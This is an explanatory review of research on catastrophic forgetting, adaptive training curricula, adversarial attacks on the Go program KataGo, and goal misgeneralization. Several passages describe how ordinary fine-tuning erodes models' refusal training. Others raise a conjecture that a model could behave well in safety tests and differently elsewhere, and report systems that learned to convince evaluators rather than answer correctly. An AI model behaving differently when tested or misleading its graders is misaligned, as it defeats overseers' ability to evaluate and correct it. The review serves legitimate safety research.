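Replay was less effective in reinforcement learning. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that replaying stored experience delayed and slowed an agent's forgetting but did not prevent it. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet quantified how forgetting in such agents depends on task similarity.

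Replay also requires the old data. Storing it takes space and may breach privacy rules, and a company that adapts somebody else's model may never have had it. A low loss on pretraining text doesn't guarantee the model has kept behaviour it learned after pretraining, such as refusing dangerous requests.

### Protecting important weights

A developer without the old data can penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this by minimising

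loss on the new task + λ Σₖ Fₖ (θₖ − θₖ,old)²

Here θₖ is the k-th weight and Fₖ measures how sensitive the model's earlier answers are to that weight. In the one-weight example, the penalty is λ(w − 1)², which has the same form as the first task's loss, so the result is again a compromise between the two tasks. In a real network, the penalty approximates the old loss only near the old weights.

Estimating Fₖ takes extra computation and a stored number for every weight, which is a heavy burden for large models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, reduced this burden by protecting the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Its final accuracy averaged 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best standard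 reinforcement learning method. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. Their method penalises the absolute size of each change. Using a squared penalty instead lowered accuracy to 57.4%, which they attribute to many small changes adding up.

Developers can also freeze the old weights and add a separate module for each task. According to *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), this can almost eliminate forgetting, but the model grows and the tasks benefit less from one another.

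### Training on the model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source, such as people or another model. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current model writes the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on maths, chemistry questions, software tool use and a robot task. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. With reinforcement learning, performance on tests of earlier abilities hardly changed as the models learned the new task, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting.

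Their explanation is that many different models can solve the same new task, and reinforcement learning finds one close to the original. Suppose a question has two correct answers. The original model gives the first 50% of the time, the second 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives 83% for the first and 17% for the second. If the outside source always uses the second, supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards giving that answer 100% of the time. Both models would be perfect on this question, but they differ in their KL divergence from the original:

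KL = Σ q(answer) × log(q(answer) / p(answer))

where p is the original model's probability for an answer and q is the new model's. The divergence is 0.51 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no model that always answers correctly can have a lower divergence than the first.

The researchers measured how far the trained model's answers diverged from the original model's on the new task, weighting answers by the original model's probabilities. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image problem and 71% in language models. In the image problem, no measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for more than 58%. The choice of answers mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In the image problem, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct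 labels closest to the original model's behaviour.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained models on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on others, including safety tests. The answers used for supervised training came from a larger model. The table gives the drops in percentage points, and a negative drop means a slight improvement.

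| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
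| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the original model's correct answers still caused severe forgetting if they generated the answers only once. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting. They also found that divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting, so the explanation in *RL's Razor* may be incomplete.

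Reinforcement learning does not fully prevent forgetting. On the five tasks that Luo and colleagues used, average accuracy with supervised fine-tuning fell from 62.8% right after training on each task to 40.3% at the end of the sequence. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%. Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies underestimated forgetting because those studies used a narrow range of tasks, or older datasets that might have been in the models' pretraining data. Many algorithms can penalise divergence from an earlier model, measured on the current task. Luo and colleagues found that this penalty did not reliably reduce forgetting, because the behaviour worth protecting occurs on other inputs.

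Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks lack. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward with examples. One copy of the model gets a worked example and acts as the teacher. Another copy answers without the example, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. A model trained this way learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, whereas a model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost each skill once it began the next.

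This method took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning. With a 3-billion-parameter model it did worse, because the model was too poor at learning from examples to be a useful teacher. It also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. Self-distillation keeps a model close to its original version, which preserves its faults as well as its abilities. In a theoretical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) found that self-distillation carries over some of the original model's errors, which supervised fine-tuning can remove.

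### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Companies usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. Further training on harmless material can weaken this behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three such models on four ordinary datasets in turn, covering general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got past the model's safety training. The table gives averages over the stages of training.

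| Fine-tuning method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty for diverging from the original model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Selected fifth of the data | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

In a related test, the rates before any fine-tuning were 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for Llama. Part of the increase may be specific to this design, because the researchers put general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals. The rates also varied widely between stages.

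For the selection in the last row, Bach and colleagues measured the size of the gradient that each example produces, which shows how strongly the example would change the model, and kept the examples closest to the median. A random fifth of the data helped much less, so the benefit did not come just from using fewer examples. The examples with the largest gradients often had very short answers, unlike the model's usual long ones. Selection also protected other abilities. Training on medical questions lowered Qwen3's maths accuracy by 32.5 points with the ordinary method and by 2.5 points with selection. Selection needs 51% more computation.

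Bach and colleagues think examples with large gradients undo safety training by pulling the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. In their tests, models trained on such examples produced outputs closer to the pretrained model's than models trained on the selected examples did. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed reasons, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. If so, later training would need to change very little to weaken it.

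EWC's mixed results show that a method for preserving skills may not preserve refusals. In a second set of attacks on Llama, 31.0% succeeded after fine-tuning with EWC, slightly more than the 27.8% that succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Shared mechanisms, separate policies or repeated overwriting

Developers may also alternate between kinds of training instead of going through each once. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* proposes that the result depends on how much useful structure the stages share and how easily the model can tell them apart.

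| | Stages easy to tell apart | Stages hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Much shared structure** | One general mechanism | One general mechanism |
| **Little shared structure** | Separate policies, selected by a cue | Repeated overwriting |

The post calls these outcomes an ecological generalist, a conditional policy and strategy churn, and predicts that real systems will mix all three. Faster switching should favour shared mechanisms, because the model has less time to build separate ones. If safety tests resemble only one kind of training, a model with separate policies could behave well in the tests and differently elsewhere.

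The post offers this conjecture as a best guess and reports no experiments. One of the researchers who worked on the regression experiments commented that their networks had shown two of the three outcomes, repeated overwriting and a general mechanism. Those experiments did not test for the third, separate policies.

The classification also has no separate category for compromise. If the two tasks in the one-weight example alternate at every step, with a learning rate of 0.1, w ends up moving between 0.11 and −0.11. This is close to the result of mixing the tasks, even though they share nothing and the model cannot distinguish them.

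A reader objected that a single switch between training stages gives a model no reason to learn a selector. Each policy is always right during its own stage, so the model would need to choose between them only if the stages overlapped or kept alternating. The writers agreed and said they had in mind training that alternates between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which they think may be common in AI companies.

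In the model with a cue, the objection seems to depend on how clear the cue is. Suppose w and v both start at zero and each stage of training lasts until its loss is zero. After the first task, both weights are 0.5. Training on the second task moves them to w = 0 and v = 1, which solves both tasks after one switch. Training never rewarded the model for keeping the first answer, but the cue kept the second task's updates from changing it.

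If the cue is faint (c = 0.1 or −0.1), the same procedure mostly changes w. After one switch, the loss on the first task is 3.77, which means the first task is almost completely overwritten. After 100 switches, the loss on the task the model just left is only about 0.07. A network that first has to learn to recognise the stage is probably closer to this case, so repeated switching would matter more.

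### Traces of when the model learned something

A model would need information that distinguishes the training stages to select a policy by stage. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found that language models carry information about when they learned something. The researchers replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with made-up ones and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on facts about each group in turn.

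Afterwards, the researchers asked the model about the made-up names and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute. The average activations for the six groups lay roughly along a line, in the order of training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy. It also worked on names it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained the model on all six groups mixed together from the start, probes did no better than guessing.

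The signal mainly reflects how recently the model trained on a group. Retraining on an old group moved it to the recent end of the line. But after 30 epochs of training on all the groups mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time. Recency alone can't explain this, because by then the model had seen every group equally recently. Activation size and the model's confidence did not fully explain the signal either.

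In a two-stage version, the researchers fine-tuned the model to report the stage in which it had learned a name. It was right 79.8% of the time for names left out of this fine-tuning, compared with 50% for guessing. The model can therefore use the information when trained to do so. The experiments do not show that models use it in ordinary operation, or that the signal arises when a model trains from scratch. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the facts were artificial.

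The signal indicates when the model learned about the person in a question, but the policy selector proposed in the forum post would need to recognise which kind of training the current input resembles. The signal was also much weaker for individual training examples. When every person appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased the difference completely.

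## Training environments that change with the learner

In the studies of forgetting, researchers decided in advance when the training data would change. A training program can instead measure how well an agent is doing and select its next environments based on the results. The aim is to keep giving the agent environments it can learn from, so that it can eventually handle ones nobody planned for.

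### From one environment to a family of them

An agent that trains in a single maze can memorise the route. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which for mazes means placing the walls at random in each episode. Researchers call each resulting environment a level.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that drawing levels at random rarely produces structure. Blocks scattered over a grid almost never form the corridors of a maze. Random drawing also ignores what the agent can already do, so many levels may be trivial or impossible for it.

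In 2019, OpenAI used automatic domain randomization, a method that responds to the agent's performance, to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. Training began in one simulated environment. Whenever the agent did well at the edge of the current range of some property, such as the size of the cube, the program widened the range. The policy worked much better on a real hand than one trained on ranges that people had set. But it had also trained on a wider range of conditions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gradual widening mattered.

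POET, another system from 2019, mutates terrain for simulated two-legged walkers and trains a population of walkers alongside it. It keeps only terrain on which a walker's return falls between 50 and 300, and discards the rest as too easy or too hard. This produces specialists, each suited to its own difficult terrain. Dennis and colleagues note that the work on POET did not examine whether this training helps agents in new environments.

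### Why low reward is a poor guide

A program can find hard levels by looking for those where the agent earns little. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and the program has three levels to choose from.

| | Cheese walled in | Empty room | Winding maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse's average reward | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Best possible average | 0 | 1 | 1 |
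| Regret | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

A program that selects for low reward picks the walled-in cheese, which can teach the mouse nothing. Regret is zero there and in the empty room, which the mouse has mastered, so a program that selects for high regret picks the winding maze. Dennis and colleagues saw selecting for low reward fail with a simulated hopping robot. An adversary pushed on the robot's joints to lower its reward, and once they removed the limit on the adversary's strength, the reward fell to zero and stayed there.

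Regret-based environment design aims for the policy whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible:

minimise over π: max over θ of regret(π; θ)

This is the minimax regret objective. Suppose every success earns between 0.8 and 1, every failure earns 0, and some policy succeeds in every solvable maze. That policy's regret never exceeds 0.2. A policy that fails in even one solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.8 there, so the objective rules it out. If that maze made up one level in a thousand, the failure would barely lower the average reward. Dennis and colleagues prove a general version, which requires the gap between the rewards for success and failure to be larger than the spread of rewards within either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar argument about proxy goals.

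Learning can also stall under this objective. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one. A mouse that guesses will have a regret of 0.5, and training cannot lower it. If its regret in ordinary mazes is 0.3, a program that looks for the highest regret will keep offering the doors, although the mouse can learn only from the mazes. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning does stagnate in this way and proposes a refined objective that lets it continue.

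### Finding, keeping and editing levels

Regret depends on the best possible policy, which is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate regret instead of calculating it exactly. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a rival agent alongside the main agent, while a third network builds the levels. It estimates regret as the rival's best return on a level minus the main agent's average return, and both the rival and the builder earn more when this difference is large. An impossible level earns them nothing. If faster solutions earn more reward, the builder does best with the easiest level that the main agent still fails, so difficulty rises gradually.

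Training the builder is hard because it places many blocks before it receives any reward. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random instead and selects among them. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, describe a robust version that repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random level and run the agent in it without updating its weights.
2. Estimate the agent's regret, and store the level if the estimate is high enough to earn a place in a limited collection.
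3. Pick a stored level, favouring those with high estimates and those not used recently, and train the agent on it.
4. Update that level's estimate.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes a few random edits to each level after the agent trains on it, such as adding or removing blocks. It then runs the agent in the edited level without training and stores the level if the estimated regret is high. This relies on small edits changing regret only slightly, so that levels similar to a useful one are probably useful too. Over many edits, empty rooms become complex mazes.

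Running the agent on random levels without training on them seems wasteful. Jiang and colleagues prove that training on them can raise the agent's worst regret above the minimum by up to

2 × (highest return − lowest return) × share of random levels

If returns range from 0 to 1 and 10% of levels are random, the limit is 0.2. If 50% are random, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the program choosing levels could do better by changing alone, but training may never reach one.

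### How much the adaptation added

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested agents on twelve mazes not used in training, with five training runs per method and 100 attempts at each maze. The table gives the average success rate and the results for two of the harder mazes.

| Method | All twelve | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that lowers reward | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 39% | 45% | 2% |
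| Domain randomization | 62% | 45% | 43% |
| PLR | 71% | 55% | 54% |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% | 97% | 52% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 90% | 86% | 72% |

In the 2020 experiments, PAIRED solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%, while domain randomization never solved either. Two years later, domain randomization with 0 to 60 blocks per level did better than PAIRED overall. Much of PAIRED's early lead therefore came from how researchers set up the comparison.

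PLR and domain randomization used the same random generator, so their agents could meet the same levels. The nine-point difference between them is the closest thing here to a comparison at equal breadth, and it is modest relative to standard errors of four and five points. ACCEL's lead is larger but harder to interpret, because the random generator seldom builds the structured mazes that editing produces. A direct control would train a new agent on a fixed, shuffled mixture of every level ACCEL trained on, but none of the baselines did this.

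ACCEL's advantage held up in a much larger maze, 51 squares on each side, where agents trained with ACCEL succeeded in 53% of attempts and those trained with PLR in 25%. Simulated walkers still struggled in new conditions. In one version of the experiment, agents never trained on stairs. Those trained with ACCEL completed a staircase course in 12% of attempts, compared with 2% for PLR.

DeepMind applied related methods on a far larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D world with an enormous number of possible games. Its 2021 agents could earn some reward in nearly all of the hand-designed games that DeepMind had kept out of training. Their 2023 successor, AdA, could work out a new game within a few attempts, about as fast as people, without any change to its weights. DeepMind also compared two ways of choosing AdA's training games from the same pool, which held breadth constant. Agents trained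 on games that a program had selected for difficulty did better than agents trained on games drawn uniformly.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

A common estimate of regret is the agent's best return so far on a level minus the return its network predicts. Suppose the mouse always reaches the cheese in an easy maze, but its network predicts only 0.7. The estimate is 0.3, although the true regret is 0. In a solvable maze where the mouse has always failed and the network predicts 0.1, the estimate is −0.1, although the true regret is 1. Because the first estimate is higher, the program would send the mouse back to the maze it has already mastered.

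In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found this kind of error in simulated wheeled robots that sense their surroundings by laser. They collected 2,500 levels, from ones the robot never solved to ones it always solved. Neither of the two standard estimates reliably picked out the levels the robot solved only sometimes, and both gave high scores to levels it had already mastered. When several robots shared a level, PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization.

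Their remedy is a simpler score called learnability:

p(1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on the level. The score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest at p = 0.5. For the winding maze, the score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The training program runs the agent on, say, 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. It then trains the agent on an equal mix of these and new random levels for a while before selecting levels again.

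To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again, since it might have done badly on some through bad luck. Agents trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on these worst levels than agents trained with domain randomization, PLR or ACCEL, but with a single robot, all the methods had about the same average over the full set. The training levels came from the same generator that domain randomization used, so the benefit came from choosing which levels to practise more often, and it appeared mainly on rare hard levels.

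True regret also worked well when the researchers could measure it. In the single-robot task, scoring levels by 1 − p worked as well as scoring them by learnability when the researchers allowed only solvable levels. It did poorly when they included impossible levels, because those levels have the highest 1 − p.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoid predicting returns altogether. Their program makes a trial update on each new level, measures how far the weights move, and then discards the update. If an update moves the weights by α times the gradient, the expected improvement on that level is roughly

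(distance moved)² / α

With a gradient of length 2 and α = 0.1, the weights move 0.2 and the expected improvement is 0.4. On unfamiliar mazes, this method scored 0.964 out of 1, compared with 0.808 for the best earlier method (both scores are averages of the middle half of the results). The formula describes a single small step along the true gradient, but in practice agents estimate the gradient from a few noisy attempts. The noise also moves the weights, so a large movement doesn't always mean the agent has learned something.

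### Situations the generator rarely produces

A selection program can only choose among the levels it receives. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes the agent can ignore the key and walk around the door, so only the few mazes that require the key teach the agent to use it.

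Mead and colleagues replaced random generation with a trained generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it, so the generator gets feedback on each part of the maze and does not build areas the agent never sees. They also estimate regret from the highest return the agent's network predicted during an attempt. If the mouse gets next to the cheese, where its network predicts a return of 0.9, and then leaves and earns nothing, the estimate is high. Networks can predict too high a return in impossible mazes, so a maze scores zero until the agent has solved it at least once. This rule also excludes solvable mazes that the agent has not yet solved.

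On test mazes that required the key, PLR did very badly with the older estimates and much better with the new one. Learnability did poorly too, despite its success with the robots. The trained generator did best, and its lead widened as the training mazes grew from 13 squares per side to 17 and 21. It took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL. A designer who knew about the key could instead generate more mazes that need it, but the study did not compare the method with such a fixed mixture.

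### Language models as teachers and as learners

A score based on an agent's returns can fail to show that a losing agent is close to winning. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, used a model that accepts video to choose each agent team's next task from recordings of the team. The teams fought battles in StarCraft. They trained on a sequence of 16 tasks drawn from 12 maps, and then for 10 million more steps on each of three new maps. The table gives their final win rates on the new maps.

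| Earlier training | 10 units against 11 | 3 units against 4 | 8 units against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Tasks chosen at random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Tasks chosen by PLR (two versions) | 4% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 3% and 0% |
| Tasks chosen by the model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Tasks chosen by the model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

Random choice is a useful control because it draws on the same tasks without responding to the team. It beat both versions of PLR on two of the maps, and PLR's choices had little variety. The model with video clearly beat random choice only in the battle of three against four. In the battle of eight against eight, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. No team trained on all the maps mixed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether presenting tasks one after another helped.

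In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) use language models to redesign the training environment. One model analyzes a map of the path a household robot took and lists the robot's weaknesses, such as passing too close to furniture. Another rearranges the furniture to target those weaknesses, for example by narrowing a passage. So far they have demonstrated the generator but have not trained a robot in the rooms it produces.

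In reinforcement learning on maths questions, a language model usually attempts each question several times. It learns little from a question if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. In 2025, Thomas Foster, Anya Sims and colleagues used the learnability score to favour questions that a model solved only sometimes. This improved training compared with ordinary sampling from the same questions, so the gain did not come from a broader set. Maths questions are still a much narrower test than training an agent across many kinds of software.

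### Gaps that self-play leaves

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy, but training may not reach one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to beat its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and every version loses to the next. Also training against older copies reduces this problem, but the agent still faces only strategies that some copy has used.

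*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes two ways to widen the coverage. One method, MAESTRO, keeps a separate collection of high-regret environments for each past opponent, because the hardest combination need not involve the opponent or the environment that is hardest on average. The other method searches for weaknesses in a trained agent. It divides a simulated football pitch into 160 areas and looks in each for situations where the agent does much worse than some other policy would. It found that TiZero, a strong football agent trained by self-play, made errors such as going offside.

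The best-known gap is in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play and plays far better than any person. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary came to win over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur player learned the strategy and beat KataGo with it. Copies of KataGo probably seldom played this way against one another, since the strategy works only against an opponent with that weakness.

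Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add positions from the attack to its training. The second was to train KataGo in repeated rounds, each against a new adversary. The third was to train a Go program with a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring strategy. The repeated rounds closely resemble regret-based environment design, because in each one an adversary finds situations where the program fails and the program trains on them. From these rounds, KataGo seems to have learned to handle the particular attacks it met, but not a general way to judge whether a ring of stones is safe.

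## How the training distribution selects an agent's goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. KataGo's losses to its adversaries were instead a failure of skill, because it misjudged which stones were safe. Whether goal misgeneralization happens depends heavily on which situations the agent encountered in training.

### Competent, correctly rewarded and wrong

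*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was simply a failure of ability. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it moved skilfully around the obstacles but kept following the partner and losing reward, although it could observe the penalties. It scored worse than if it had stood still, which would have earned about zero.

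Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent be able to pursue the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but behave in a way that fits some other goal. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not represent a goal internally.

The training reward must also have been correct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a contrasting example in which training on people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Those systems did what they were rewarded for. The sphere-visiting agent received no reward for following its partner as such, so correcting the reward would not have helped.

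It can be hard to tell whether a failure came from goal misgeneralization or from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, gave detailed answers to questions about how to commit crimes. This was goal misgeneralization if the people who graded its training answers would have preferred a refusal, but the result of a faulty reward if they would have rewarded the answer. Graders would probably have disagreed about which response was better.

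### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Going right had brought the same reward as going for the coin in every training level, and it was apparently easier to learn.

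A program kept generating new layouts, which taught the agent to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. A share of 2% was enough to mostly prevent agents from heading for the end of the level instead of the coin, and larger shares helped further. Each mixture stayed fixed throughout training, so the improvement did not require a changing distribution.

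An agent can often collect displaced coins without having learned to seek them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, an agent trained only with coins at the end of the level got the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it only 3.63 percentage points less often, so the agent probably collected most of its coins because they were in its way.

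An agent's inductive bias also affects which proxy goal it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although training had not favoured colour over shape. In another maze, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

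An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contain evidence against it. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses it when monsters catch it. Shields protect the agent from monsters but earn no reward. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step test episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The 25-step episodes rewarded apples and not shields, but they included too few situations in which that difference affected the score.

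### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this observation into a theory. Suppose the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner of the maze. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. This is the case when the cheese is in the corner. A level θ is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does worse than the best possible by more than C on the true goal:

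regret(π; θ) > C

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in use. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose that it finds some policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that meets this standard,

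V(π; training) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′; training) − ε

but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and falls well short on the true one:

V(π; use) < max over π′ of V(π′; use) − βC

Here V(π; training) and V(π; use) are average returns for the true goal over the training levels and the levels met in use.

Their other theorem concerns minimax regret, which judges a policy by its worst level. In their basic setting the agent sees the whole level, so some policy has zero regret everywhere. If training comes within ε of that ideal, then

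max over θ of regret(π; θ) ≤ ε

and it follows that

V(π; use) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′; use) − ε

for every possible mixture of the levels. The share α does not appear, so it makes no difference how rare the distinguishing levels were.

Suppose α = 1%, ε = 2% and C = 0.8. A mouse that always runs to the corner does perfectly in 99% of training levels. Even if it earns nothing in the other 1%, its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, it can lose more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average there. Minimax regret rules this mouse out, because its regret exceeds 0.8 in the levels where it fails. Ordinary training with 3% distinguishing levels would also rule it out, because its average loss would be more than 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024.

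The result about average return shows only that training could produce the corner-seeking mouse. Whether it does depends on inductive bias, which the theory leaves out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for training that cannot distinguish two goals at all. Like the first result, it shows that an agent may learn the wrong goal, but not how likely that is.

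The guarantee for minimax regret covers only levels that the training program could have chosen. If the mouse can't see the whole level, as with the two identical doors, some regret may be unavoidable, which weakens the guarantee. The reward must also be correct in rare levels. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for reaching an empty corner in one level out of 1,000. The bug would hardly affect ordinary training, but a program that searches for high regret could find the faulty level and train the mouse on it repeatedly.

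### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small grid worlds modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the generator from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Domain randomization drew levels from this fixed distribution. The regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL, started from the same generator but trained more often on levels with high estimated regret. Every final test used levels meant to distinguish the two goals.

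| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which fixed sampling worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

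Below these shares, the agents trained with domain randomization still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they did well on the proxy goal. They had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn. A 2% share was enough in CoinRun but not in two of these worlds, so the safe share differs between environments.

Regret-based training usually still worked when distinguishing levels were rarer. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination and worked well in every world at every share above zero. The researchers could calculate exact regret because the worlds were small.

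The more practical estimate of regret was the best return achieved on a level during training minus the agent's latest average return there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so agents seldom achieve a high return there by luck, and the estimate is often too low. For example, suppose an agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a distinguishing level, and still opens one. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 0 but the true regret is 2. In an ordinary level where the agent once opened three chests and now averages two, the estimate is 1, so the program would choose the ordinary level. Wrong estimates affected ACCEL even more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL's ability to edit levels gave it more freedom to follow them.

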